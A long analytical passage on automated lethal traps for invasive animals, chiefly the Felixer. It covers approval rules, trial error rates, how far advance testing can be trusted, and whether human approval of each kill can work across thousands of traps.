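Western Australia had the clearest sequence of approval steps as of July 2023, as described in the WA Feral Cat Working Group's *Felixer grooming traps*. The user completes training, runs the machine in photo-only mode for four weeks, twice the national minimum, and sends the results to the state's risk assessor with an application to use the poison 1080. The user receives a voucher to buy the poison only after the assessor approves the application. Until then the machine has no poison to fire, so the state doesn't have to trust the user to wait.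 An ordinary cat-control programme needs no animal ethics approval, but anyone who wants to try the machine on foxes has to ask for ethics advice.

Victoria's rules came later and were stricter about place. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that the state allows the device only for feral cats and only on specified Crown land, and that senior public land managers must apply for a permit before deploying it.

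### What an authorization has to fix

Taken together, these rules cover most of what an advance approval needs, though no single document covers all of it.

| What to fix | What the Felixer's rules already provide |
|---|---|
| Device version | The New South Wales order applies to any Felixer, whatever software it runs |
| Threshold or mode | The parks service insisted on conservative mode for 24 months; the New South Wales order leaves the mode open |
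| Target species | The national registration is for feral cats |
| Area | New South Wales assesses each location; Victoria limits use to specified Crown land |
| Season | National guidance rules out the whelping season where dingoes are protected |
| Stopping conditions | Ten cartridges per machine, in most cases; no arming if photo-only trials show too many mistakes |
| Who reads the records | Western Australia's assessor reads the photo-only results before arming |

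The most obvious gap in the New South Wales order is that it doesn't specify a version. It defines a Felixer by who developed it and who supplies it, so a laser-only machine from 2020 and one with a newly updated AI camera both qualify. The order also has no end date, although an agent working for a landholder needs fresh authorisation at least every 12 months. A simple fix would be to return the machine to photo-only mode for retesting after any update that changes what it fires at. Users would object, with some reason, because the firmware changes often and many of the changes are improvements. An approver might accept a shorter retest.

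The cartridge limit is a crude but fairly good stopping condition. National guidance caps the load at ten cartridges unless monthly servicing is impractical, so a machine under that cap that goes badly wrong can hit at most ten animals before somebody has to visit it. That would be tolerable for kangaroos but disastrous for a species with a few dozen animals left, and an approver could reasonably insist on a limit of two where such a species lives.

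The limit on mistakes needs to be defined more carefully. National guidance is that nobody should arm a Felixer if it wrongly identified more than 0.5% of off-target species in photo-only trials, but it is unclear what that is a percentage of. If an assessor counts every pass together, thousands of mice and vehicles can hide a poor record with one species of bettong. The figure also doesn't distinguish animals that the poison would kill from those that would tolerate it. In standard mode the Western Australian machines misidentified about 0.7% of everything they detected, which is above the limit, yet Wayne and colleagues judged the risk to native animals insignificant because the species concerned tolerate the dose. A better rule would set a limit for each species at risk and continue to apply after the machine is armed.

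That requires someone to keep checking. Western Australia's Felixer requirements include giving the assessor the photographs taken before the device is armed, but not those taken afterwards. For bait programmes, the state asks users to report key outcomes to a named coordinator. An authorization for a device that photographs everything it fires at could easily require at least as much reporting, and specify how often.

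### Who answers for a particular death

Critics of advance approval object that it leaves nobody accountable for a particular animal's death. The regulator approved a cartridge, an officer approved a site and a company wrote the software, so when a bettong dies each can blame the others.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can happen even when everybody means well. In their example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the military commander will decide where it is safe to use. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had too little training and overrates the weapon. The tracing condition fails because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. The same could happen with traps. The engineers might know that their camera was trained on very few pictures of some ground-nesting bird, while the ranger believes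 that an AI camera recognises everything. Each additional approval makes it easier for every approver to assume that another one checked the software.

One person should sign for each trap as a whole, knowing what that version fires at in that place and accepting the blame for what it kills there. Western Australia goes part of the way by requiring anyone who opens a Felixer or holds a key to its cartridges to train first in the use of the poison 1080, but that training doesn't make anyone responsible for the whole machine.

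Whoever approves the trap in advance then answers for each death by answering for the decision that allowed it. If they expected the machine to fire at one in every thousand wallabies that passed, they can't claim to be surprised when it does. They owe people an explanation of why that rate was acceptable and whether this death is consistent with it. The Felixer's records help because they include the time, the place, a photograph and the animal's speed and angle. A neighbour whose cat had died could learn much more from those records than from finding its body in a spring trap.

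Some people will find this accountability too thin, because nobody considered the particular cat that was killed. Whether that matters depends on whether people owe a cat individual consideration, which no permit design can settle. But many complaints about accountability are more practical. The neighbour wants to know whom to ring and wants it not to happen again. A named approver is more useful to them than a ranger who tapped "yes" on one picture, because the approver can tighten the setting or take the machine away.

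## Which animals the devices hit by mistake, and whether advance testing finds this out

An approver can only answer for a trap's rate of false firing if somebody has measured it. Of the three devices, the Felixer has the fullest published record, with trials in desert, forest, farmland and wildlife sanctuaries. John Read, who heads the company that develops it, is an author of three of the four main studies and reviewed the report on the fourth. His involvement is a reason to check the counts carefully, although the Tasmanian study, which declares his position, reports the worst result for the Felixer.

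### The four main trials

For *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) put 20 Felixers in a fenced paddock in the South Australian desert for 41 days. About 50 feral cats lived there, along with bettongs and bilbies, small marsupials that conservationists had reintroduced. The machines fired 33 times, always at a cat, and did not fire on 1,024 other passes. Those included 201 by vehicles, 30 by people and 246 that the researchers could not identify, which leaves 547 by animals. Of these, 358 were by birds, most of which kept standing in front of the same two machines, and only one was by a bilby. The useful part of the test was the 165 passes by bettongs. Earlier photo-only trials on the same reserve had also shown that false firings there would be very rare.

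Wayne and colleagues worked in forest with many more animals roughly the size of the targets. In conservative mode, the devices made one mistake in 4,296 detections of non-target animals, hitting a tammar wallaby. In standard mode, they made 28 mistakes in 3,733 detections, hitting 18 woylies, five western grey kangaroos, four tammars and a western brush wallaby. The overall error rate in standard mode was 0.7%, but it was 3.4% for the kangaroos and 1.7% for the tammars. Nearly a fifth of the detections in conservative mode were numbats, almost all of them captive at Perth Zoo, which lowered that mode's error rate somewhat.

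The choice of site mattered as much as the machine's setting. Wayne and colleagues deliberately put some machines beside thickets where tammars live. The pesticide regulator's formula divides false firings by all images of non-targets, after leaving out species such as woylies that tolerate the poison well. By that formula, the machines beside the thickets had an error rate of 1.5%, while the same model in the same mode had a rate of 0.10% at a forest site chosen for its cats. Both rates are based on two misidentified animals, so the gap is rough, but an assessor who saw only the thicket rate would judge the machine very differently from one who saw only the forest rate.

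Pedler and colleagues had the largest count. Of the 17,425 passes photographed in Sturt National Park, in the Strzelecki Desert, 304 set a machine off: 292 by cats, one by a fox, eight by red kangaroos, and one each by a euro (another kind of kangaroo), a bilby, and a tumbleweed blown past in a dust storm. None of the 273 passes by people set a machine off. Cats walked past 1,144 times, so the machines did not fire on about three-quarters of those passes.

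In *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) tested how the Felixer would handle Tasmania's native predators, several of which are about the size of a cat. They kept the machines in photo-only mode throughout, at nine field sites in Tasmania, one in New South Wales and two wildlife sanctuaries. The machines identified Tasmanian devils as targets on 23.10% of 528 passes, about half the rate for cats. They identified spotted-tailed quolls as targets on one of 507 passes and eastern quolls on none of 154. Rickards and colleagues think quolls escape because they have shorter legs than cats and tend to run past where a cat would walk.

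Devils are endangered because of a contagious facial tumour, and Rickards and colleagues concluded that the machine was unsafe to use around them without changes. Advance testing worked here, because the researchers found a serious fault before they had sprayed any devils.

| Trial | Felixer and setting | Non-targets identified as targets | Cat passes identified as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moseby and colleagues, South Australian desert | Lasers, armed | 0 of 1,024 | 33 of 43 (77%) |
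| Wayne and colleagues, Western Australian forest | Lasers, conservative mode | 1 of 4,296 | 31% when armed |
| Wayne and colleagues, same region | Lasers, standard mode | 28 of 3,733 | 42% when armed |
| Pedler and colleagues, New South Wales desert | Mostly lasers, armed, several modes | 11 of 16,277 | 292 of 1,144 (26%) |
| Rickards and colleagues, mainly Tasmania | Lasers, photo-only | 122 of 528 devils, 0 of 154 eastern quolls | 48% |

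### Two error rates from one trial

Pedler and colleagues give the Felixer's target specificity as 99.93%, meaning that it held fire on that share of the 16,277 passes by non-targets. However, 11 of its 304 firings, or 3.6%, were at non-targets.

Easy cases inflate the 99.93% figure. About 70% of those 16,277 passes were by small rodents, vehicles or wind-blown debris. For red kangaroos, the error rate was 8 in 1,191, about ten times the overall rate.

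The 3.6% depends on how common cats are. If cats had been a tenth as common in the park and everything else had stayed the same, the machines would have fired at about 29 cats and 11 other things, so more than a quarter of the firings would have been mistakes.

Something like this happened in a fenced sanctuary for reintroduced mammals that was part of the trial. Cats got in twice, and Pedler and colleagues moved in some Felixers to kill them. The machines fired twice, once at a cat and once at a bilby. The bilby probably survived, since an average adult would have to swallow one and a half cartridges to get a dose that kills half the bilbies that take it. But a programme close to eradicating cats will spend its last months in similar conditions, with few cats and many native animals, so a rising share of its firings will be mistakes even if the machine is no less accurate than before.

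### What a stricter setting costs

The laser-only Felixer lets fewer target animals pass without firing in standard mode than in conservative mode, but it also fires on more non-target animals. In Sturt National Park, devices in conservative mode fired on 0.41% of kangaroo passes and 20% to 23% of cat passes. In standard mode, they fired on 2.25% of kangaroo passes and 40% to 43% of cat passes. For every thousand passes by each animal, standard mode therefore fires about 200 more times on cats and 18 more times on kangaroos.

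The two kinds of mistake are linked because some cats behave like kangaroos. The Felixer logs its reason for not firing, and Wayne and colleagues examined the reasons logged for 134 passes by cats. In 19% of passes the reading from the bottom beam did not fit, in 11% the cat was too fast for the gel to hit it reliably, and in 8% it was too slow. The minimum speed exists mainly to spare grazing kangaroos, but it also spares a cat that stops to sniff at the machine. If the minimum were lowered to hit more of those cats, the device would also hit more grazing kangaroos.

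A cat that a machine doesn't target may come back and trigger one later, as at least three did in Moseby and colleagues' study. In the one armed trial that Wayne and colleagues ran in standard mode, the machines eventually targeted all five individual cats they detected, compared with somewhere between a third and two-thirds in the conservative trials, though five cats are too few to prove much. The delay can put protected animals at risk. The cat that the Felixer killed in the fenced sanctuary had walked past a machine six times unharmed, and it died 30 days after staff first detected it there.

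Firing at the right animal does not always kill it. In the main part of the Sturt trial, Pedler and colleagues know of 24 cats out of 190 that survived a firing. In 18 of those cases, staff had not loaded enough cartridges, so the machine made a loud noise but sprayed nothing. One collared tom that survived this way lived near the Felixers for another nine months, and the cameras never recorded him in front of one again. No classifier setting would have prevented these loading errors.

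Whether the extra cats justify the extra kangaroos also depends on how much good killing the cats does, and the trials give weaker evidence on this. South West NRM's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* reports that cat activity in the Western Australian trial fell by up to 49%. Wayne and colleagues report that it fell by 44% in the same weeks at a comparison site with no Felixers. Only one of their four armed trials showed a significant drop relative to the comparison site. They suspect that new cats moved in quickly.

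### How much a clean record proves

The machine made no mistakes in 154 passes by eastern quolls, but its true error rate could still be above zero. Suppose it mistakes an eastern quoll for a cat on one pass in 50. Each pass then has a 98% chance of going well, and the chance that all 154 go well is 0.98 to the power of 154, or about 4.5%. That is unlikely but not absurd, and it is close to the 5% that statisticians conventionally use as a cut-off.

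If a machine makes no errors in n passes, the highest error rate p consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the eastern quolls, this gives 3/154, or about 2%. At that rate, a machine that one quoll passed every night would fire by mistake about seven times a year.

By the same calculation, the mistake rate for the 165 bettongs in the South Australian paddock could still be as high as 1.8%. Wayne and colleagues' minimum of 100 numbat passes would have allowed a rate of up to 3%, and the 793 passes from the zoo lower that limit to 0.4%. Showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 passes without a mistake. Rickards and colleagues report that researchers in New South Wales have recorded over 4,000 passes by spotted-tailed quolls with no mistakes. Nobody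 is likely to collect 3,000 passes outside a zoo for a marsupial with a few dozen animals left, so the devices are hardest to test on the species that a mistake would harm most.

The rule assumes that passes are independent, but passes in a sanctuary are not, because researchers build up numbers quickly by recording the same few captive animals again and again. If one quoll in 30 has an unusual gait that the machine mistakes for a cat's, a test on six captive quolls will most likely miss the problem, however many times they walk by.

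Photo-only trials have their own bias, as Wayne and colleagues found when they compared them with armed trials. In conservative mode, the machines identified 52% of cat passes as targets in photo-only trials and 31% in armed ones. This is probably because an unharmed cat gets used to the machine and repeatedly walks past it side-on, while a sprayed cat dies or stays away. In standard mode, the share of non-target passes identified as targets also fell, from 1.0% to 0.4%, partly because the machines beside the tammar thickets were in photo-only mode. So the advance test overstated both the cats that the armed machines would target and the native animals they would hit, which is the safer direction for an error.

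### How an approval goes out of date

A trial tests one version of a device in one place. Landscape South Australia's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* describes six Felixers on twelve square kilometres of a Kangaroo Island farm. In six weeks they fired at 13 of the 20 cats they encountered and at none of over 1,300 other animals. Reardon-Smith names the same island among the places outside the desert where users later recorded false firings at koalas, lambs and other animals. She gives no rates and does not match the animals to the places, so her account doesn't show how common these firings were. Still, the clean result on one farm evidently did not predict how the devices would perform everywhere else.

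Most testing has happened in reserves, where the devices are unlikely to encounter lambs. Peel-Harvey Catchment Council's *Dryandra Woonta Felixer Report* (2023) describes its trial, on farmland in Western Australia, as one of only two on private property. Error rates at a single site can also differ from the national rate. Rickards and colleagues report that by March 2022 the manufacturer's database showed Felixers identifying 1.6% of kangaroo passes across Australia as targets, compared with about 0.65% in the Sturt trial.

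Moving the machine to another region can also change how much a mistake harms the animal. Wayne and colleagues could call false firings at western grey kangaroos harmless because an average adult would have to swallow about 238 cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of those that take it. Eastern grey kangaroos are far more sensitive. By Rickards and colleagues' figures, a single cartridge is that dose for an eastern grey of about 28 kg, and their machines identified three of 45 eastern greys as targets. How much of the gel a kangaroo would lick off is unknown, but an approver who relied on the western finding to call false firings at eastern greys harmless would be making a mistake that counting false firings could not reveal.

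Even when an official approves a suitable machine for a suitable place, a small change in conditions can make it misidentify animals. The bilby in the fenced sanctuary set off a Felixer after staff had dragged the ground in front of it smooth to look for cat tracks. In an early trial by Read and colleagues, the machines identified 21 of 218 tammar passes as targets because of a rock in front of one of the sensors.

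The traps' software changes faster than the sites where they are used. Read and colleagues' machines identified 82% of cat passes as targets and Moseby and colleagues' fired on 77%, while the laser-only machines in Sturt National Park never got above 43%. Pedler and colleagues think the manufacturer's later changes, which made the software more cautious, may explain the gap. If so, the clean record and high kill rate in the South Australian paddock came from a program that new machines no longer run. Because of the 11 upgrades, the Sturt figures are an average over about a dozen versions.

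The biggest change was the AI camera. Pedler and colleagues used it for 601 trap-nights (one trap set for one night), during which it fired on 44% of cat passes and made no false firings. It matched the catch rate of the loosest laser mode with fewer mistakes, and only a better sensor can improve both at once. But the absence of false firings is weak evidence of a lower error rate. The older models made 11 false firings in 4,723 trap-nights, or about 1.4 per 601, so a machine no better than them would still have made none about one time in four. According to South West NRM, Western Australia's conservation department has since tested AI-equipped machines for just over 12 months across 2025 and 2026, which should give a much larger sample.

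A camera also has a weakness that lasers do not. Its software identifies animals by patterns learned from training photographs, and some of those patterns come from the place rather than the animal. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes the first demonstration of this, in which a classifier trained at a fixed set of camera stations learned to associate species with the vegetation and lighting there, and did worse elsewhere. The paper concludes that almost any model will lose some accuracy at a new site, and that conditions change even at a fixed site as the ecosystem around the camera changes.

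Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, measured how much accuracy a classifier lost on new photographs in Britain. He trained it on 28 kinds of British mammal and bird and tested it on pictures held back from the same collection, where it scored 0.99 out of 1. On photographs from a separate citizen-science project, it labelled 88.8% correctly, though the two measures are not quite the same. Of the pictures it labelled as cats, 38% showed something else or nothing at all. It also labelled all three photographs of native red squirrels, which came from a single visit, as grey squirrels, the invasive species that Britain wants fewer of. A Felixer's lasers would screen out many of the empty frames, since something has to cross the beams first, but they would do little to distinguish two animals of the same shape.

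Fergus then rebuilt the classifier on a newer base model, using the same training pictures. Overall accuracy rose to 90.6%, and the number of roe deer misclassified as fallow deer fell from 407 to 126. But the number of animals misclassified as muntjac, a small invasive deer, rose from 91 to 242, and most of these were roe deer. English law sets a close season for roe deer but none for muntjac. An automatic muntjac trap running this software would have become more dangerous to roe deer after the upgrade, even though the classifier was more accurate overall.

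Raising the confidence threshold barely changed the first version's overall accuracy. Fergus chose stricter thresholds using the original collection and applied them to the new photographs. The classifier then reported fewer animals in empty frames and made fewer mistakes about cats, but it missed more animals of other species. A rival system, SpeciesNet, gives a more general label such as "deer family" when its confidence is low. When it named a species, it was right more often than the other systems, but it also missed the most animals. A trap could likewise be set not to fire on a general label, but it would let more targets go.

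*WildIng* (2026) tries to build a classifier that works better in new regions, where the species may differ from those in the training set. A classifier may give an unfamiliar animal the closest label it has. In Fergus's test, a system built for continental Europe identified two British animals as a raccoon and a chamois. Larger models have not solved the problem. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) covers 546 camera traps, and Fergus summarises its finding as poor performance at many sites, with a continuing need to adapt models to each one.

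An approver can therefore ask a manufacturer where its test pictures came from. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends testing on sites that the classifier has never seen, because a random sample held back from the training sites will overstate its accuracy. Felixer users already have to test at each new site, and some resent it. One national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

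### Pets, and faults that every machine shares

All the trials counted a firing at any cat as a success, even if the cat was a pet, and the researchers had no way to tell whose cat it was. Better pictures would not always have helped, because more than half the cat detections on Wayne and colleagues' monitoring cameras were of black cats that the researchers could not tell apart. The trials also took place where pets were unlikely to turn up. Wayne and colleagues set their machines on forest tracks closed to the public, and the only people their Felixers detected were staff. So the published error rates don't measure how often the devices hit pets.

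Small dogs differ slightly, because a trial can at least record them as mistakes. Wayne and colleagues rated the risk to them as high, since they are too short to break the top beam and a fraction of one cartridge can kill them. Read and colleagues had warned that the machine would not suit places with threatened small native cats or dogs, for much the same reason. Refining the shape rule would not help the machine tell apart animals of the same shape.

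Finally, the number of machines in use limits testing. Some faults, like a jammed latch, a muddy lens or that rock, affect a single machine, but a software fault affects every machine running that version. Adding machines therefore doesn't average it out, whereas adding spring traps might average out slight differences in how people set them.

Mistakes that are rare with a few machines also become regular with many. At the rate of the laser-only models in the Sturt trial, one machine fires by mistake about every 430 nights. A team that tests three machines for two months could easily see no mistakes. A thousand machines would make two or three every night, mostly with the same kinds of animal in the same posture, and a faulty upgrade could change which animals all thousand machines fire at by mistake, all at the same time.

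## Whether a person can be asked in time across thousands of traps

In principle, a person who approved every shot could stop the two or three mistakes a night that a thousand Felixers would make. They would need to keep up with the requests, answer each one before the animal left, and have a working connection to every trap. Keeping up would be the easiest of these if the traps sent requests only for animals they would otherwise have killed.

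### How many requests 1,800 traps would send

The firing rate in Sturt National Park gives a rough idea of how many requests a person would have to answer. Pedler and colleagues recorded 304 firings in 4,642 trap-nights, or about 0.065 per machine per night. If each of Waiheke's roughly 1,800 spring traps were a Felixer in country like Sturt, the network would fire about 118 times a night. At 30 seconds per picture, one person could answer all the requests in 59 minutes, and about four of them would be for non-targets. However, the trap-nights listed for each model add up to 5,324, not 4,642, which would reduce the number of requests to about 103 a night.

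Answering the requests takes an hour a night, but someone has to be awake all night to do it. Over a ten-hour night, a request would arrive about every five minutes, and roughly one in ten would come in while the person was still answering another. Keeping one person on duty every night takes 3,650 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. A programme that already makes 47,000 trap checks a year on foot could probably afford this, and several smaller programmes could share the cost.

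Judging every pass is a much bigger job. The Sturt machines photographed 17,425 passes. At the same rate per machine, 1,800 machines would photograph about 6,760 a night, and judging them would take 56 hours, enough to keep six people looking at pictures all night with hardly a break. They could find the cats that the software let go, about 330 passes a night at this scale, but most of their pictures would show mice, vehicles and blowing debris. They would have about 200,000 pictures to judge each month. Pedler and colleagues limited the number of separate cameras they used to monitor cats because a denser array would have produced over 100,000 images a month, more than they thought they could manage.

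The workload also depends on where the machines stand. Outside the fenced sanctuaries, Felixers on tracks beside a fence fired at 10.5 cats per 100 trap-nights, and those on other tracks fired at 2.0. With 1,800 machines, those rates would produce 189 and 36 approval requests a night. Inside the sanctuary, where staff were targeting one cat at a time, the machines fired twice in 384 trap-nights. At the rates recorded there, 1,800 machines would produce about nine requests a night but about 8,900 animal passes. Approving each firing therefore becomes less work as a programme approaches eradication, but judging every pass does not.

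New Zealand's targets are smaller and can be far more numerous. The Bluff Hill Motupōhue Environment Trust runs about 1,000 hand-reset traps and several hundred automatic ones on a forested hill near the southern tip of the South Island (BHMET 2025). In the second half of 2025, its hand-reset traps killed 0.17 animals per 100 trap-nights, while its AT520-AI traps, which it ran with the species check switched off, killed 2.52. Chatham Restoration Trust's *Trap network updates* report a much higher rate for the AT220, which is the same trap without the camera. In three months of 2025, 124 of them killed 425 possums and 1,572 rats. That may be an overcount, because the Motupōhue trust found that its own AT220s had logged about twice as many kills as they had made.

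| Traps and place | Requests a night from 1,800 traps | Answering time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-reset traps, Motupōhue | 3 | 2 minutes |
| Felixers, fenced sanctuary in Sturt National Park | 9 | 5 minutes |
| AT520-AI traps, Motupōhue | 45 | 23 minutes |
| Felixers, South Australian desert (Moseby and colleagues) | 72 | 36 minutes |
| Felixers, all Sturt trials | 118 | 59 minutes |
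| AT220 traps, Chatham Islands | 320 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

If a person had to approve only stoat kills, there would be almost nothing to approve. Waiheke's network of 1,700 traps caught 258 stoats in five years, or about one a week, according to *Celebrating Predator Free 2050 progress from Waiheke to Akaroa* (frainger, 2025), a post on the Department of Conservation's blog.

All these figures depend on software that can pick out the animals worth asking about. On Motupōhue, the software labelled only about two-thirds of a sample of images correctly, so the trust checked every picture by hand. Each trap sent about ten pictures a day. At that rate, 1,800 traps would send 18,000 a day, which would take 150 hours to check at 30 seconds each, or 25 hours at five seconds each. The trust looks after about 190 traps and cameras, including those it monitors for other groups, and already calls the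 work "unaffordable in the long term".

### Whether the animal is still there

Remote approval is useful only if it arrives while the device can still kill the animal. Let T be the time the animal stays within reach after the device detects it, and D the time from detection until the answer arrives. Compared with letting the device fire by itself, the programme keeps a share of kills equal to the probability that T is greater than D.

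The Felixer leaves almost no time to ask a person, because a cat crosses its beams in a fraction of a second. In Sturt, a software fault delayed one firing by 60 milliseconds, and the gel missed the cat. A person would need longer than that to look at a picture, even with a perfect connection.

An animal eating the lure in a Multi-trap may stay longer than a cat walking along a track, and the share of kills kept depends heavily on how long it stays. Suppose that animals are equally likely to leave at any moment, however long they have already been there, and that the average stay is m. The share of kills kept after a delay of D is then e^(−D/m). With a one-minute delay, a trap where animals stay ten seconds on average keeps about one kill in 400. If they stay a minute on average, it keeps 37%, and if they stay ten minutes, 90%. For the Multi-trap, m is the average time an animal spends standing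 where the blow would kill it humanely, which is shorter than the time it spends in the trap.

A one-minute delay is fairly optimistic. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* compares several systems that send alerts from wildlife cameras. TrailGuard, which looks for tigers and people, sends an alert about 30 seconds after the camera is triggered. Fergus's own system took about six seconds in bench tests, but that excludes the upload, which can take tens of seconds over a weak mobile link. An early version opened a picture one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the part that had arrived, and sent no alert. A satellite-linked camera in Gabon had a median delay of 7.35 minutes. After the alert, the person still has to pick up the phone, look at the picture and reply. With a total delay of eight minutes, even the trap where animals stay ten minutes on average keeps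 only 45% of its kills.

The average delay can also mislead. Suppose that half the answers take 30 seconds and the other half take ten minutes because the person was asleep. If animals stay a minute on average, the trap keeps about 30% of its kills, nearly all of them from the quick answers. Using the average delay in the formula would give about 0.5%. One reliably quick person would therefore preserve more kills than a modest improvement in everybody's speed.

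Some of the lost kills are only postponed, because animals come back. If each visit has a 5% chance of lasting long enough for a person to answer, ten visits give a 40% chance that at least one does. The animal keeps hunting in the meantime. Approvals should expire, because by the time a late one arrives, the animal may have moved or another may have taken its place. A shot that misses is worse than no shot, because it can teach a cat to stay away.

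Sending the request earlier, while the animal is still approaching, would give the person more time to answer, but it would also produce many more requests, most of them for animals that never enter the trap. Using trail cameras beside some of the Motupōhue traps, the trust counted more than 25 encounters for each kill. In most of them, the animal only passed by or looked at the trap from outside. If every encounter produced a request, the 45 requests a night in the table would become about 1,100, which would take more than nine hours to answer.

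### Getting a picture out of the bush

Many of the networks that conservation groups use were built to report that a trap has gone off, which takes very little data. The Department of Conservation's comparison of these networks gives a maximum message size for only one of them, 100 bytes. A small photograph of 50 kilobytes would take 500 such messages. The camera in Gabon avoided this problem by sending only the name of the species that its software had identified. A person who receives only the word "cat" can't check it, so asking them to approve the kill would delay it without adding any judgement.

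The AT520-AI uses a faster radio network that can carry pictures, but the trap has to be within range. On Mt Te Kinga, on New Zealand's West Coast, the best place for catching animals may have no signal, and the team may have to move the trap 20 metres to get one, according to Predator Free NZ. Lightning has also destroyed one of the relay posts there. On Motupōhue, the first batch of camera and radio units failed because of the weather. These faults matter less when a trap can kill without a connection. Under per-kill confirmation, the trap can't kill anything while it is offline, so the share of kills kept has to be multiplied by the share of time the connection works. A trap that gets no answer does at least spare non-targets too.

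Waiheke may be better placed than most areas to ask a person in time. Gift of the Gulf's *Remote monitoring pest trap pilot* reports strong coverage for trap sensors, and Auckland Council now uses a system on the island that grew out of the pilot. But the pilot tested only sensors, not live pictures.

Sending pictures also raises a privacy problem, depending on which pictures the traps send. In Sturt, a system that sent pictures only of intended firings would have transmitted no pictures of people, while one that sent pictures of every pass would have transmitted 273.

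### Mink traps that hold the animal until somebody comes

The best evidence that a person can decide whether to kill each animal over a large area comes from eastern England. American mink, which escaped from fur farms or were set free, have wiped out many populations of water voles there. Martin and Baker (2026, *Landscape-scale eradication of American mink*) report that volunteers under professional supervision functionally eradicated mink from 5,853 square kilometres within three years. They used cage traps on floating rafts and fitted each trap with an electronic monitor. When a trap door closed, the monitor alerted a trapper, who came to kill a mink or release any other animal. The number of mink caught per 1,000 trap-nights fell by 73% to 100% a year. None of the last ten females caught in summer showed signs of breeding.

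Delay doesn't matter with the cage because the animal can't leave. T is as long as the trapper needs, and the programme keeps nearly every kill. The connection also matters less, because the message only has to show which door has closed, and the trapper identifies the animal by looking into the cage. Martin, in *Smart mink traps*, says that the text message and email go out within two minutes and that the monitors reduce visits by 97%.

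Martin and Lea (2020), in *A mink-free GB*, report that trap alarms in Cambridgeshire reduced visits per mink caught by 99% over three years, though this figure is based on only 18 mink. They also report that the alarms almost never miss a closed door and send a message every 12 hours to confirm they are working. Fewer visits matter partly because volunteers tend to give up after checking an empty trap hundreds of times.

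Martin and Lea think this could work on a far larger scale than Waiheke. Their plan to clear all of Great Britain budgets £12.5 million for 50,000 monitored traps and rafts at £250 each, out of a total in the high tens of millions over about ten years. So having a person decide about each animal across tens of thousands of traps is at least a serious proposal.

The result may not apply elsewhere. Earlier trapping had already greatly reduced the mink in eastern England, and a ring of traps around the area kept newcomers out. The project shows that holding traps can succeed, but not that they are faster or cheaper than automatic kill traps, because nobody ran those alongside. Most importantly, mink were scarce. If 1,800 cages caught rats and possums at the rate the Chatham Islands traps killed them, people would have to make about 320 journeys a night. Each journey could take an hour, even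 if the decision about the animal still took 30 seconds.

### Pig traps worked by telephone

Bait can hold animals in place for a while without a cage. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Corral Traps, Drop Nets and Suspended Traps* (Gaskamp, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes a trap used in southern Oklahoma, a steel cage nearly five metres square hung about a metre above a pile of corn. When a webcam detected movement, a laptop sent a message to the trapper's phone. The trapper watched the live video until the pigs had gathered underneath and dropped the cage remotely. Somebody then went to the trap and shot them.

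The suspended cage took 0.64 hours of work per pig, compared with 1.9 hours for drop nets, which a person had to release from close by, and 2.3 hours for corral traps, whose gates the pigs triggered themselves. The cage also removed about 88% of the estimated population, while the corral traps removed 49%.

The 0.64 hours leaves out the time the trapper spent looking at the phone. Each drop caught about eight pigs, which saved 13 to 14 hours of work compared with corral traps. Checking a few alerts would take far less time than that, but watching continuously might use up the saving. In *Spatial behavior of socially isolated wild pigs (Sus scrofa) following sounder removal*, which used a similar system, an observer monitored live footage from five in the afternoon to six in the morning. That is 13 hours a night for one trap, although the same observer could watch several.

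Later comparisons are mixed. Taylor, Buxton and Beasley (2025), in *Evaluation of common trap types*, found no difference in time per pig between corral traps, drop traps and nets that pigs push their way under. However, US Department of Agriculture research suggests that traps remove more pigs when a person triggers them. RFD-TV's *USDA's new Smart Trap Program is not as efficient as researchers hoped* reports that remotely closed traps reduced pig density by about 53%, compared with 30% for traditional ones. The advantage comes from timing, because a person can wait until the whole group is inside. That is a good reason to involve a person, but it has little to do with deciding whether a particular pig should die.

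The phone traps also need mobile coverage. Lavelle, Snow and colleagues (2025) had no coverage in a mountain forest refuge in Hawaii, so they used traps that the pigs set off themselves (*Trap evaluation to optimize wild pig removal efforts in remote settings*). They caught 435 pigs, with about 54 minutes of work per pig. Trapping was easier there than in Oklahoma because the refuge was fenced and full of pigs, but the result shows that traps can take little labor without anyone watching.

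### Robots that hunt lionfish

Radio signals fade quickly in seawater, so a person who wants to approve an underwater kill usually needs a cable. Each lionfish robot built by the American non-profit Robots in Service of the Environment is connected by cable to an operator at the surface, who watches the camera picture, steers the robot up to a fish and decides when to stun it. Delay is rarely a problem, because lionfish have few predators in the Atlantic and tend not to flee. But each robot needs its own operator, and usually a boat. The COTSbot identifies starfish itself, so it doesn't need an operator to do this.

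### Shooting cats one at a time

A hired shooter also decides whether to shoot each cat, and the Sturt trial allows a rough comparison of costs. Pedler and colleagues estimate that the Felixers cost A$274 for each cat they fired at in July 2023 and A$597 in August, when they fired at fewer. A professional shooter with a thermal scope and a drone cost A$299 per cat over five nights in August and A$571 over five nights in October, when cats were scarcer. At that site, having a person choose each cat cost about the same as using Felixers, though the Felixers could work all year and in any weather.

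The comparison looks different for a single cat in a large area. When the first cat got into the fenced sanctuary, staff set cage traps for 210 trap-nights and leghold traps for 540, and searched with spotlights on 15 nights. These methods all leave the decision to kill to a person, and none caught the cat. A Felixer eventually killed it. The Felixer deployment cost A$8,210, out of about A$30,000 for the whole effort, by one reading of the researchers' figures. Pedler and colleagues warn that the methods ran at the same time and may have affected each other, so this one case is weak evidence.

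### What it costs to hold an animal alive

Trappers have a duty to check traps that hold animals. English law requires them to check live-capture traps every day, and New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act requires an inspection within 12 hours after sunrise on each day that a trap is set. Texas A&M AgriLife Extension's *Trapping*, which is guidance and not law, advises checking pig traps within 24 hours and accepts a camera in place of a visit.

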